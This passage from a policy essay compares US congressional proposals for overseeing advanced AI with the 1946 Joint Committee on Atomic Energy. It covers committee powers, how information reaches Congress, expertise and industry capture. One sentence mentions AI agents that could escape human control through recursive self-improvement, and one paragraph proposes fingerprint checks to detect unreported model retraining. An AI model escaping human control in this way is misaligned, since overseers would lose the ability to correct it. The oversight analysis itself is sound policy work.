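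Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan made the most direct appeal to the 1946 model. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she wants a bipartisan committee of both houses modeled on the Joint Committee, and an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China. In a post on December 7, Slotkin (2026) said the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", as Congress had arranged for nuclear energy. No committee can pass a law alone, so she presumably means the Joint Committee's power to write bills and take them to both houses.

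The Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, has a plan with a narrower purpose. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* concerns automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It argues for a special committee on the grounds that the danger is large and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Hickenlooper wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, a closely related idea, and Van Hollen would prohibit forms of it that could let AI agents escape human control.

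Joint select committees have a mixed record on urgent problems. Congress set one up in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit, with six members from each party and a guaranteed vote in both houses on whatever they proposed. The members did not reach an agreement by their deadline. A committee divided evenly between supporters and opponents of a pause on AI might also fail to agree.

In October, Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, proposed a different body in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). Her commission would consist of congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and public interest and business representatives, including AI developers, and would first report within six months. She compares it to the 9/11 Commission, whose recommendations Congress wrote into law. In the meantime, she would put independent reviewers inside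 the AI companies and require government safety reviews.

### Access to what the agency is doing

The law required the Commission to report to the Joint Committee. No law requires AI companies to keep a congressional committee informed about their unreleased models. A committee could subpoena a company's records, but, as with the plutonium experiments, its members would first have to suspect that the records existed.

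The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, and the two houses can create a joint committee without the president's signature. But legally requiring the NSA or a company to report would take a law. According to Senator Hickenlooper's office, Democrats could have as many as 56 Senate seats, but they would need 60 votes to end a filibuster and two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Any committee they set up in 2027 would therefore probably start with much weaker rights than the Joint Committee had.

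Congress has built up such rights in stages before. The Senate created its intelligence committee by resolution in 1976, after investigators exposed abuses by the CIA and FBI. In 1980 a law required intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", the phrase from the 1946 Act. The four years between those steps would be a very long wait in AI.

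If the government held a model, the most useful right would be automatic notice. A law could require the agency to tell the committee within a day whenever it retrained the model or changed who could approve its use. Cleared committee staff could then visit without warning and compare the running model's digital fingerprint with the last one reported. A mismatch would alert members to an unreported change even if they did not know what to ask.

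### Expertise, capture and the separation of roles

The Joint Committee got much of its expertise from people who worked for the program it oversaw, such as Agnew. An AI committee would be tempted to do the same, since many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the in-house technical office that Congress lost in 1995. Van Hollen's version of the office would be independent of the executive branch, which would help members judge an agency's claims about its own model. But the old office often spent a year or more on a report, and several new models can appear in that time, so a new office would also need engineers who could run tests and answer questions within days.

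A permanent committee would probably attract members with a local interest in AI. Luján's state has Los Alamos, which already runs an OpenAI model. Other members would come from states where AI companies employ many people or are building data centers. AI companies and their investors put more than $100 million into political groups for the 2026 elections. The atomic program of 1946 had no comparable private industry to defend it.

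Baird's commission would not last for decades, so it would be less likely to grow attached to the program. But AI developers would help write its recommendations about their own obligations, and the commission could not check later whether anyone had followed them. Congress could instead limit how long members served on a permanent committee. The Senate limited members of its intelligence committee to eight years until 2004, when it dropped the limit because members had to leave just as they had mastered the subject.

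Letting other committees keep their authority over AI would be a better protection. House subcommittees outside the Joint Committee later investigated the human experiments and the fallout in Utah. Hickenlooper's committee would complement the others, which gives it an advantage on this point over one with the Joint Committee's near-monopoly on legislation. Van Hollen points out that AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate. A single committee that controlled all AI bills would also be making rules for banks, hospitals and schools. If Slotkin's committee had the Joint Committee's powers, Congress could limit those powers to the most capable models and any model the government held.

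The proposals are weakest on separating the people who build AI from those who regulate it. Hickenlooper wants the next majority leader to hold AI companies accountable while promoting competition and open-source innovation, and Baird wants the government to control the risks while keeping the American lead. After 1954, the Commission similarly had to both promote and regulate an industry. Slotkin wants a pause as well as a committee, so her committee would start out restraining the industry. But McMahon was also known for wanting restraints on the atomic program before he became one of its most determined promoters.

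If the government started its own AI project, the members of Congress who wrote its budget would want to show that the money had been well spent. Congress could leave the budget to the armed services or energy committees and limit the AI committee to investigating, with the same access to secrets. The agency might then ignore the AI committee, because the Commission had listened to the Joint Committee partly to protect its budget. Congress could reduce that risk by copying what it did after the Fermi reactor dispute and requiring the model's safety reviewers to publish their findings, with only the dangerous technical details removed. The agency would then have to answer them in public.
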